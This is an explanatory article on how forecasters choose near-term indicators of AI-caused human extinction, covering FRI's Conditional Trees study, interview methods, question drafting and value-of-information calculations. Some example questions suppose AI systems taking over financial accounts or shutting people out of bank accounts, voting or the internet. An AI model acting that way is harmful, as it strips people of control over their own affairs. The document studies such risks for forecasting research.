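# Forecastable indicators of catastrophic AI risk and how conditional trees select them

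## Why forecasters look for early indicators of AI catastrophe

A forecastable indicator of catastrophic AI risk is a question about the coming years or decades whose answer would change an informed person's estimate of the chance that AI kills most or all of humanity. Candidates include how much revenue AI will bring in by 2030 and whether developers will have to disable a system that has started taking over financial accounts. Forecasters look for such questions because the one they most want answered, whether AI will cause human extinction this century, will resolve too late for anyone to use the answer.

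Much of the work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its main study of the subject, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), calls the distant event the "ultimate question" and defines it as the global human population "falling below 5,000 individuals at any time before 2100", where AI has to be "a proximate cause of such reduction". The study calls this extinction for short, though a few thousand people might still be alive. The user lbiii posted the question on the public forecasting site Metaculus as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). It is scheduled to resolve on 1 July 2100, when a forecaster who is thirty today would be 104.

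### The trouble with scoring extinction

Forecasting became a measurable skill because people found ways to score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and over many questions they separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Whether humanity goes extinct by 2100 is only one question, which is too few to make that distinction.

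In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, described a project in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score these forecasts. If it survives to 2100, the sceptics will score 0.000001 and the worried group 0.0625. Those scores will be only weak evidence that the sceptics were right, because the worried group also thought survival was three times as likely as extinction.

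Betting does not solve this problem. A prediction market sells shares that pay out if an event happens, and traders read the price as a probability. In a market on extinction, "Yes" shares would pay out only if everyone were dead, so only holders of "No" shares can ever collect. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is probably why the large exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi list no plain extinction market. Manifold, where people trade in play money, does have such markets, but *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* finds that they trade more like opinion polls. Even traders who are confident in "No" have better uses for their stake than tying it up for decades. Sites that award points have the same weakness. A comment under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* passes on half-joking advice to enter the lowest probability Metaculus allows on its extinction question,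 since forecasters who do so can lose points only if they are dead.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that the main problem is that people who overestimate a risk of this kind lose money steadily, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes. The collection problem may have a partial fix, since the economist Robin Hanson has suggested tickets to refuges, which would be worth something to survivors. The post proposes betting on near misses instead of the disaster itself, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or a conventional war involving nuclear powers. Such events are survivable and recur, so bettors can lose money for errors in either direction.

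How far ahead a forecast looks may also affect what people are willing to claim. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They read this as consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a bad score. The same pattern would appear if the danger from AI really is decades away, so it does not show that the proponents are wrong.

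### What a proxy has to do

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions resolve quickly, but their bearing on extinction is open to argument, while questions that plainly bear on it may take decades to resolve. A forecastable proxy is meant to be both rigorous and relevant, so it has to resolve soon and clearly, and its answer has to change the estimate of the long-run risk.

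The meaning of "soon" varies. Karger and colleagues mean events that resolve within a few years, whereas McCaslin and colleagues use questions that resolve in 2030, 2050 and even 2070, which are soon only compared with 2100.

A question has clear resolution if two people would agree on whether the event happened, even if they disagreed about everything else. Slides from the Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) call this the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" fails. In AI, "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (the study of what goes on inside a model) fails until someone defines "major". Forecasters use the term operationalisation for making a question precise in this way.

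The answer to an indicator question must also change the distant estimate. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which meets the other two requirements perfectly but is useless as an indicator. In their worked example, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win. If the question is instead whether AI is strong at software engineering by 2030, the chance is 45% after a yes and 10% after a no.

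The event must also be likely enough to be worth watching for. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues give it a prior probability below 0.001%, so a question about it will almost certainly resolve "no" and forecasters will learn nothing from it. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more probable but would barely change the estimate. Useful questions lie between the two, and McCaslin and colleagues use a measure called value of information to find them.

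Such questions are rare. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in the project with the 25% and 0.1% groups judged a set of short-run questions by how much the answers would narrow the gap between the two groups. The best question would close, in expectation, about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap.

### Conditional probability, and proxies that cause nothing

Changing the estimate means replacing it with a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that a person has been vaccinated halves their chance of catching an infection, and then learning that they have spent time with someone infectious multiplies it by 3.5. If their chance of catching it this winter was 10% at first, it would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

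Write U for the infection and c for the vaccine. Then P(U) is 10% and P(U|c), the probability of U given c, is 5%. The two possible answers to "has this person had the vaccine?" have to average out to the original figure:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

If half the population has had the vaccine, and the risk is 10% overall and 5% for vaccinated people, then the risk for unvaccinated people is 15%, because 10% = ½ × 5% + ½ × 15%. Likewise, a forecaster who thinks both answers to a question are possible, and who would raise their estimate of the risk after a "yes", must lower it at least slightly after a "no". The same equation applies throughout a conditional tree, with extinction as U and an indicator question as c.

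The equation does not require c to cause U. The vaccine changes the probability of infection by acting on the body. A positive test changes that probability much more, but it does not cause the infection, which the patient already had. McCaslin and colleagues allowed both kinds of link in their trees, and in the interviews they did not probe which kind an expert had in mind. The distinction hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal for policy. Just as banning the test would not cure the patient, preventing an indicator event may leave the underlying danger unchanged.

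Sometimes an event is evidence of higher risk but also helps to reduce that risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Will Aldred, questioned the finding that experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable incident with AI. Aldred accepted that such an incident would be evidence of a more dangerous world, but said it might also lower the risk by frightening leaders and the public into taking it seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each question. It added that in another of its studies, whose worried participants overlapped substantially with these experts, warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would have *lowered* the worried group's estimate, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. A conditional forecast combines both effects,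 so a reader cannot tell from the figure alone how large each one is.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Forecasts of AI risk may concern either catastrophe or extinction. In FRI's 2022 tournament, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. Extinction is a much stricter condition. Counting all causes, the tournament's experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, so survey estimates of one cannot be compared with estimates of the other without adjustment. A catastrophe may also be an indicator of extinction, since most forecasters would have reason to revise their estimates of extinction risk if AI had already killed millions of people.

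### The forecasters and the platforms

Superforecasters are generalists with exceptional records on short-range questions. The label comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues' Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin each year, and they credit this partly to grouping their best forecasters into elite teams. The questions were mostly about geopolitics and economics, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the record covers short time horizons. Nobody has yet tested superforecasters on events decades away.

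The domain experts here are mostly researchers in AI safety, AI governance or machine learning. They know more about the technology than superforecasters do, but they usually have no comparable forecasting record. People who choose to study a danger may also have been more worried about it to begin with.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability on a public question. Users don't bet money. The site scores them as questions resolve and combines their answers into a community forecast. On Manifold, users trade shares using play money, and the market price serves as the community forecast.

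### From expert panels to trees of questions

Structured methods for collecting expert judgment long predate concern about AI. In the Delphi method, which Bernice Brown described in a 1968 report for the RAND Corporation, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The method gathers opinions on questions that someone has already chosen. Conditional trees also draw on the Bayesian network, a type of diagram that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each node in the diagram is an uncertain event, and the links between nodes carry conditional probabilities. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, simple enough that the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed learned the basics in around ten minutes.

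The idea of using short-term questions to tell which distant future is coming took its present form in *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020). Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to reconcile two largely separate schools. Scenario planners imagine several futures in detail without saying how likely each one is, while probabilistic forecasters give precise probabilities on questions that are often too narrow to guide decisions. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed clusters of questions that would give "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge" (quoted in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, 2022). Foretell, a forecasting site run by a think tank at Georgetown University, put the proposal into practice and later grew into the RAND initiative. Its analysts break a broad issue into the forces that drive it, look for observable signals of each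 force, and write questions about those signals. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, presents a later version of the procedure, which adds a filter to keep the questions with the highest value of information.

A cluster is a loose set of early signs of an outcome. Karger and colleagues give the example of a future in which AI upends white-collar work by about 2040, for which experts in 2015 had nominated three early signs. The experts were asked for signs that correlated strongly with the outcome but weakly with one another, to avoid redundancy. They did not have to specify how the signs were related in time. In the same report, Karger and colleagues proposed conditional trees, in which each question follows from the answer to the previous one and every branch ends in a revised probability of the final outcome. They acknowledged that trees are much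 harder to build than clusters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, showed why forecasting questions need to be chosen carefully. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war and disease, along with dozens of shorter-run events. Experts had commented informally on the draft questions, but McCaslin and colleagues concede that this did not identify the most informative ones. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, so three years of results had given no strong reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

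To choose questions deliberately, researchers in the conditional-trees study interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person which plausible events would most change their estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction, and used the answers to write 75 questions with explicit resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their estimate of extinction risk, and a small panel of concerned experts rated a selection of the questions. The August 2024 report lists the questions, ranks them by value of information, and arranges the top ones into a tree diagram for each group. By the superforecasters' ratings, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from existing platforms.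 That figure is based on very quick judgments by eight people about improbable events.

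## How expert interviews are turned into forecasting questions

A conditional-trees interview takes about an hour. The expert first gives a probability of extinction and finishes by naming a few events that would change it, usually in rough terms. Other people then turn each event into a precise forecasting question. McCaslin and colleagues published their interview script, their notes on what went wrong and the questions, so readers can follow an expert's idea through to the finished question.

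### The interviewees

The researchers wanted a mix of experts, with estimates of extinction risk both above and below 10% and estimates of the time until transformative AI both above and below 30 years. They found these experts by snowball sampling, in which early contacts suggest other people to approach. The first suggestions came from the project's funders and the researchers' own networks.

This produced a sample skewed toward high estimates of risk. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. By comparison, the median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had said 3%. To get more low estimates, the researchers added three superforecasters from the tournament who put the risk below 10%. Most of the experts worked directly on AI risk, for example in technical safety or governance, and most of the others came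 from related fields such as machine learning.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that they did not need a representative sample because they were testing a way to produce questions, not measuring expert opinion. That is reasonable, but the choice of experts still affected which questions they produced. Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs related to alignment (whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) as the best warnings of extinction. A group less worried about misaligned AI would probably have named other signs.

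### The hour

Tegan McCaslin, Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger interviewed the experts one-on-one. They began by explaining conditional trees with a diagram, and offered $1,000 to any expert whose interview led to one of the project's "highest value" questions. They did not have time to explain how they would judge value.

The interviewer then asked for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, without asking for reasons. Many interviewees hesitated, and one would say only that it was between 0.1% and 50%. The script's advice is to push for a single figure and turn down conditional answers, such as "very probable if we do nothing", because the interviewee will compare every later answer with this starting point. The interviewer usually went on to ask what main forces would raise or lower the probability over the next few decades. The answers did not go into the tree, but they helped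 the interviewer follow the expert's reasoning and could be returned to if ideas ran out.

The interviewer and interviewee spent most of the hour finding events. The interviewer asked what could happen by a first cutoff date, originally 2030, that would most increase the probability of extinction. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely. After five or ten minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer read the list back and asked for the best item. Interviewees could combine several items as long as the result was still a yes-or-no question. They then added detail and gave P(U|c), their probability of extinction if the event happened. The interviewer put both on a diagram the interviewee could see.

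The interviewer repeated these steps for two later dates, originally 2050 and 2070, so the finished tree showed one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The 10% rule was looser for these dates because an event could qualify if it was 10% likely given that the earlier events had happened. When an expert's estimate was already very high, the interviewer asked for events that would lower it.

The events that experts chose would have changed their estimates by a factor of 1.89 on average, with the middle half of the answers between 1.3 and 2. An expert who started at 10% would typically end up below 20% after seeing the warning sign they thought was the best available. The average excludes three events from one interviewee whose probabilities contradicted each other.

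### Writing the questions

McCaslin and colleagues call the expert's rough idea a prompt. A team of eight turned the prompts into finished questions, because having the experts do it would have used up the interview hour and experts have no particular skill at writing questions. For each prompt, one person drafted several versions from the interview notes, the rest of the team commented, and the interviewer had the final say. The team could then send the result to the expert for feedback.

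The writers judged each draft by how much of the expert's idea it kept, how clearly it would resolve and how much effort it would require from a forecaster. They also imagined cases in which the question would resolve "yes" even though what the expert had in mind had not happened (false positives), or "no" even though it had (false negatives).

One expert's prompt was AI doubling the rate of economic growth. A question about fast growth alone could resolve "yes" during the rebound from a deep recession. The final version avoids this by requiring real GDP in the United States or the European Union to exceed its highest previous annual level by more than 15%. It also requires software and information services to make up more than 15% of US GDP, up from about 3% in 2020, which makes it more likely that AI is behind the growth. But doubling the normal US growth rate would mean growth of 4% or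 5% a year, well short of 15%, so the question could resolve "no" even if AI did what the expert described.

The writers also moved thresholds and removed conditions so that neither answer was nearly certain. They often added a real-world comparison to help forecasters judge the thresholds. For example, a question about an AI arms race can resolve "yes" in two ways, one based on states and the other on private companies. The state route requires, among other things, that the American and Chinese governments each invest at least 0.5% of GDP in AI research over a two-year period. For comparison, the question text includes the cost of the Manhattan Project, about 1% of US GDP over five years.

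Avoiding near-certain answers can conflict with staying faithful to the expert. If an expert's idea is very improbable, the writers can only make it more likely by changing it. They also ran out of time for some prompts. The published question list marks at least ten prompts as not completed, one of them because it was too similar to another.

### Joining conditions with AND and OR

Many of the questions join several conditions with "and" or "or", and the choice affects how informative an answer is. A question's sensitivity is the share of possible futures with extinction in which it resolves "yes". Its specificity is the share of possible futures without extinction in which it resolves "no".

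The table uses made-up figures. It assumes that the two signs in each pair are equally good and occur independently of each other within each kind of future.

| Question | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One common, weak sign | 80% | 60% |
| Two such signs joined by AND | 64% | 84% |
| One rare, strong sign | 30% | 95% |
| Two such signs joined by OR | 51% | 90% |

Each weak sign appears in 80% of extinction futures and 40% of the others, so a "yes" is twice as likely in extinction futures. Both signs appear together in 64% of extinction futures (0.8 × 0.8) and 16% of the others (0.4 × 0.4), which makes a "yes" four times as likely. Joining the two signs with AND gives a stronger signal, but the question then misses 36% of extinction futures instead of 20%.

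A strong sign might be six times as likely to appear if extinction is coming, yet be absent from 70% of extinction futures. If a question joins two such signs with OR, the answer is "yes" in 51% of those futures, and a "yes" is still about five times as likely if extinction is coming. If the two signs tend to occur together, joining them with either AND or OR will help less.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the same uses for the two connectives. Ten of their 25 alignment questions combined themes in a way that no comparable question on a public platform did, and eight of those ten used AND. But each condition added with AND makes a "yes" less likely, so the question may stop being worth watching.

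The drawback of OR is that a question can resolve "yes" for very different reasons. One question about nuclear weapons would resolve "yes" if a nuclear power said it planned to put an AI system into its launch procedure, or if AI became a main worry among nuclear experts while US government spending on AI reached 0.1% of GDP. A forecaster has to give one P(U|c) that averages over both cases. The question about people losing administrative control to AI has the same problem, with five separate ways to resolve "yes".

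### One question from prompt to final text

One expert's prompt for 2030 was that it is "physically possible to create an extinction-level virus" and that "tech to create such viruses is available to small actors". Nobody can safely test whether such a virus is possible, and "small actors" could mean a terrorist group, a company or one person with a laboratory.

In an early, half-finished draft, a panel of experts would have to agree that someone could create a virus with a transmissibility above X and a fatality rate above Y, and that such a virus would have more than a 1% chance of infecting at least 95% of humanity. X and Y were still placeholders. A second condition was only a bracketed note about whether many non-state groups without huge funding could get the technology, with al-Qaeda before 2001 as a possible comparison.

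The final question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, both of these conditions hold:

- At least 60% of a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology agree that intentionally creating a pathogen that could threaten human extinction is possible, or probably will be within 70 years.
- At least 30% of the same panel agree that someone could probably produce it for less than $5 million within 70 years.

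The final question is much easier to resolve than the prompt, and a forecaster can read it without knowing any epidemiology. However, the expert was describing a world in which small groups can already get the technology, whereas the final question could resolve "yes" in 2030 because a panel expects the technology to exist in the 2090s. It depends on what experts believe, so it could resolve "no" even if a secret programme had already succeeded. It also uses cost in place of access, although a group with $5 million might still lack the skill or the materials. Because the threshold is 30%, the question could resolve "yes" even if most of the panel rejected the claim about cost.

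One superforecaster rated the unfinished draft of the question about 36 times as informative as the final version on the study's measure of value. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the rewording may explain the difference, but the superforecaster also spent only about a minute on the first rating.

Another prompt, that someone develops "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", needed much less rewriting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined this category, and the question resolves "yes" if he says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such a system exists. A panel decides in his place if he is unavailable. This keeps the expert's concept intact and avoids a long list of technical tests, but it makes the answer depend on Carlsmith's judgment and caution. If such a system existed and he was 80% sure of it, the question would resolve "no".

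### What went wrong, and what it cost

McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier, less striking ones, and they suspect that their own technique encouraged this. Following a script, interviewers asked for whatever would *most* change the estimate, which favours extreme events, and the only limit was a minimum probability of 10%. The researchers are unsure whether that minimum was high enough, because interviewees may have anchored on 10% when likelier events would have made better questions. Experts also sometimes think dangers in their own field are likelier than superforecasters do, so an event that an expert puts at 10% may seem negligible to the people who later forecast it.

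Interviewers also failed to ask for P(c), the probability of the chosen event, which the researchers regret. Without it, they could not confirm that an event met the 10% rule, calculate how informative the expert expected it to be, or check the expert's answers for contradictions. For example, an expert who starts with P(U) at 10% and says the event would raise it to 50% cannot consistently give the event more than a 20% chance, because P(c) × P(U|c) cannot be greater than P(U). The published script now includes the question.

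The default dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 suited people who expected AI to develop slowly. A warning sign in 2050 would come too late for someone who expected transformative AI within a decade. The researchers began letting interviewees choose their own dates, but they say some early interviews had already produced less useful material. They also often ran out of time, and some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format. Writers found the material from those interviews hard or impossible to turn into questions.

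The 24 interviews took only about 24 hours in total, but the team then had to write up the notes, draft and review the questions, and collect forecasts on them. McCaslin and colleagues call this labour a main limitation of the method and recommend the full version only for important topics with large research budgets. For other projects, they suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two finished questions, and they say language models might do some of the work.

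### Language models as question writers

Language models can already do much of the drafting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from news articles and company revenue forecasts, whereas the conditional-trees study started from interviews. AI agents with web access read each text and propose rough questions, and other agents add resolution criteria. Further agents grade each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent will be able to resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three pass. The system drafted 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025 and kept 1,499 after filtering and removing duplicates.

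Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of these questions were clear enough to resolve. Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. The system also resolved the questions itself, with an estimated accuracy of about 95%. Both estimates come from 100 questions that a human forecaster checked, and the margin of error is wide enough that the system's questions may be no clearer than those on Metaculus. When other forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions, they rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

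The AI agents had particular trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened. This could be a problem for indicators of catastrophe, because many of them will resolve "no" and the relevant evidence may be internal to a company or government.

A bigger difference is in how the system selected questions. It checked whether better research and judgment should lead to better forecasts, but not whether the answer would inform forecasts of a distant outcome, so a question could pass every check and have no bearing on extinction. All of the questions resolved within about three months, by the end of 2025, and covered topics such as drug approvals, bond yields and court cases. Bosse and colleagues leave generating conditional questions to future work.

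One experiment comes closer to a conditional tree. For 500 of the questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. A model researched and forecast the subquestions, and a second model used the results in its final forecast. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This is weak evidence that the subquestions were well chosen, because the forecasts that used them also drew on more research, done two days later.

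Two papers from autumn 2026 deal directly with informativeness. One of them, *CruxBench* (2026), is a benchmark that tests whether models can identify, before anyone knows the outcome, which future information would be most useful for a forecast. The paper contrasts this approach with the Forecasting Research Institute's work, which relied on human estimates of how valuable information would be for a single ultimate question.

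*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tests whether models can identify the considerations their own conclusions depend on. When researchers asked them directly, the models did worse than a random shuffle. The paper proposes running a model many times on the same problem and comparing the runs. For example, if a model forecasting whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy makes the same assumption about the airline's cash in every run, that assumption cannot explain why its forecasts differ. The result does not show that human experts have the same weakness, but it is a reason not to replace the expert with a chatbot and keep the interview script, since the script also relies on asking directly.

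Language models may be more useful for giving experts something to react to. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to build their own, and suggests that forecasters take someone else's questions and fill in their own probabilities. It also reports a small experiment at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, in which questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 were rated more informative than questions written by people. An interviewer could use such questions as a first draft of the tree and spend the interview on what the expert thinks is wrong with it.

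## How the value of a question is calculated

Once a question had its final wording, forecasters gave three probabilities for it: P(U), the probability of extinction; P(c), the probability that the answer is "yes"; and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if the answer is "yes". McCaslin and colleagues combine the three into the value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of P(U).

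A useful measure of a question's value has to count both rises and falls in the forecast as positive amounts, because otherwise they cancel out on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, gives some other event a 20% chance, and would raise the risk estimate to 30% if that event happened. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 10%, so the forecaster must drop to 5% if the event does not happen. The 20% chance of rising 20 points and the 80% chance of falling 5 points cancel exactly, as they will for any question and any forecaster whose probabilities are consistent.

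### Measuring a change of mind

McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event, if someone's probability moves from q to p, it is

KL(p‖q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise, whichever way the estimate moved.

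The logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, helps explain the formula. A forecaster who gives an event probability p scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores far below 0. KL(p‖q) is the improvement in score that someone who now believes p expects from reporting p instead of keeping q. The direction of the change matters, since going from 1% to 10% counts for 0.144, about twice the 0.071 for going from 10% to 1%.

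VOI is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U))

Nobody had to estimate P(U|not c), because the other three numbers fix it:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / (1 − P(c))

For the forecaster at 10%, a "yes" is worth 0.154 and a "no" 0.017, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. This is in nats because the calculation uses natural logarithms; base-2 logarithms would give the same quantity in bits.

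This quantity is called the mutual information of c and U. It is zero if the two events are independent. It is also symmetric, so learning whether the indicator occurred reduces uncertainty about extinction by the same amount, on average, as learning whether extinction occurred would reduce uncertainty about the indicator.

The forum post that described the question-writing experiment at Manifest 2023, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, includes code for the same calculation, except that the user enters P(U|not c) directly and the code accepts numbers that do not average out to P(U). In the post's example, someone starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and then gives conditional probabilities that average out to 13%. The post treats this mismatch as a sign that the question was informative. This is partly right, because thinking about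 the question did change the person's mind, but the score then mixes the value of the answer with the value of having thought about the question. Someone who ended up at 13% whether the answer was yes or no would learn nothing from the outcome but still get a positive score.

### The most an answer could be worth

No question can tell a forecaster more about extinction than an oracle who simply says whether it will happen. The value of hearing from the oracle is the entropy of U:

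H(U) = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

Entropy measures uncertainty, which is highest at an estimate of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches 0% or 100%. The concerned experts' average estimate was 16.8%, which has an entropy of 0.453 nats. The superforecasters' was 0.25%, which has an entropy of 0.0175 nats, about 1/26 as much. Comparing raw VOI would therefore make almost any question look worthless to the superforecasters, because they were nearly certain to begin with.

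McCaslin and colleagues get round this by dividing one by the other:

POM = VOI / H(U)

POM (percentage of maximum VOI) is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove. The forecaster at 10% has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so their question scores 0.044 / 0.325, or nearly 14%. The base of the logarithm cancels out of this ratio, so POM can be compared across sources even when their VOI figures are in different units. The code in the forum post, for instance, uses base-10 logarithms but labels its results as bits.

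The table shows how POM behaves for a forecaster who starts at 1%. The figures are made up.

| Event | Chance of event | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible, alarming | 0.001% | 50% | 0.9995% | 0.03% |
| Even chance, irrelevant | 50% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Even chance, slightly relevant | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Unlikely, worrying | 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9% |
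| Even chance, necessary for extinction | 50% | 2% | 0% | 12% |

The almost impossible event scores low for the same reason as the nuclear attack on Tokyo, and the irrelevant one for the same reason as the Red Sox result. The last row scores high mostly because a "no" would rule out extinction. People looking for warning signs tend to forget that the formula also counts what they would learn from a "no".

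*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of questions worth 5–10%. The project had a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics, and its ultimate question was existential catastrophe, which is slightly broader than extinction. In the first example, a worried participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% gives an event a 20% chance. Their risk forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. In the second, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% also gives the event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not. The formula gives POMs of about 5% and 9% respectively. At least half the participants in each group had a question that scored this well or better.

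A drawback of POM is that it doesn't show the absolute size of the VOI. For someone who starts at 0.1%, a POM score of 25% is a VOI of 0.002 nats. For someone who starts at 16.8%, a score of 1.26% is a VOI of 0.0057 nats, almost three times as much. The two groups' scores are hard to compare directly because they are percentages of very different totals.

### One superforecaster's 25%

Among the questions resolving by 2030, administrative disempowerment scored highest with the superforecasters. This is the question of whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, voting or the internet. The score depends heavily on one person, who McCaslin and colleagues report gave a 0.1% chance of extinction, a 0.5% chance of the event, and a 10% chance of extinction if the event happens.

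After a "no", the estimate would be

P(U|not c) = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. The two changes are

KL(0.1‖0.001) = 0.1 × ln(100) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.367

KL(0.0005‖0.001) ≈ 0.00015

and weighting them gives

VOI = 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.00198 nats

The entropy of a 0.1% estimate is 0.00791 nats, so the POM is 0.00198 / 0.00791, or 25%, which matches the figure in the report.

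An event with one chance in 200 could remove a quarter of this person's uncertainty because it accounts for half of their total estimate of extinction: a 0.5% chance of the event times a 10% chance of extinction if it happens is 0.05%. The event is well worth watching for if they are right that, in half of the cases where AI kills everyone, it will have happened by 2030.

The score is also very sensitive to P(c). If the same person had put the event at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the POM would have been about 5%. At 1%, it would have been 59%. Probably no one can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for an event of this kind, yet the difference changes the score by a factor of more than ten.

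### Which numbers can go together

At 1%, the superforecaster would have been at the limit of what is possible. The chance that both c and U happen is P(c) × P(U|c), and it cannot be greater than the chance that U happens at all:

P(c) × P(U|c) ≤ P(U)

P(U|c) × P(c) cannot be greater than P(U), because P(U|not c) would then be negative. The interviewers could not check this because they had not asked for P(c). McCaslin and colleagues did check it when forecasters rated the finished questions, and asked them to revise any answers that broke the rule. Rosenberg and colleagues did the same in their project.

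The rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. In a more extreme example from McCaslin and colleagues, someone at one in a million can have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 0.1%. Sceptics can be open to evidence and still expect to see little that would alarm them, because if they expected more, they should already be more worried.

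Relative risk is P(U|c) divided by P(U), or how many times as likely extinction becomes if the event happens. It cannot exceed 1/P(c). An event with a 50% chance can at most double the estimate of extinction risk, while an event with a 1% chance can multiply it by up to 100. Ranking questions by relative risk therefore tends to put improbable events at the top, which is one reason to rank them by VOI instead.

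### Why the averages do not add up

The superforecasters' average answers on administrative disempowerment were a 0.25% chance of extinction, a 16% chance of the event and a relative risk of 13.4. Multiplying 0.25% by 13.4 gives P(U|c), the chance of extinction if the event happens, as 3.35%. Multiplying that by the 16% chance of the event gives 0.54%, more than twice the overall 0.25% chance of extinction. The implied chance of extinction if the event doesn't happen is therefore −0.34%.

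This could happen without any individual breaking the rule. The person with the 25% score gave the event a probability of 0.5% and a relative risk of 100. The other seven gave it an average probability of 18% and an average relative risk of about 1. The group averages combine the one person's high relative risk with the other seven people's higher probabilities, a combination that nobody in the group believed.

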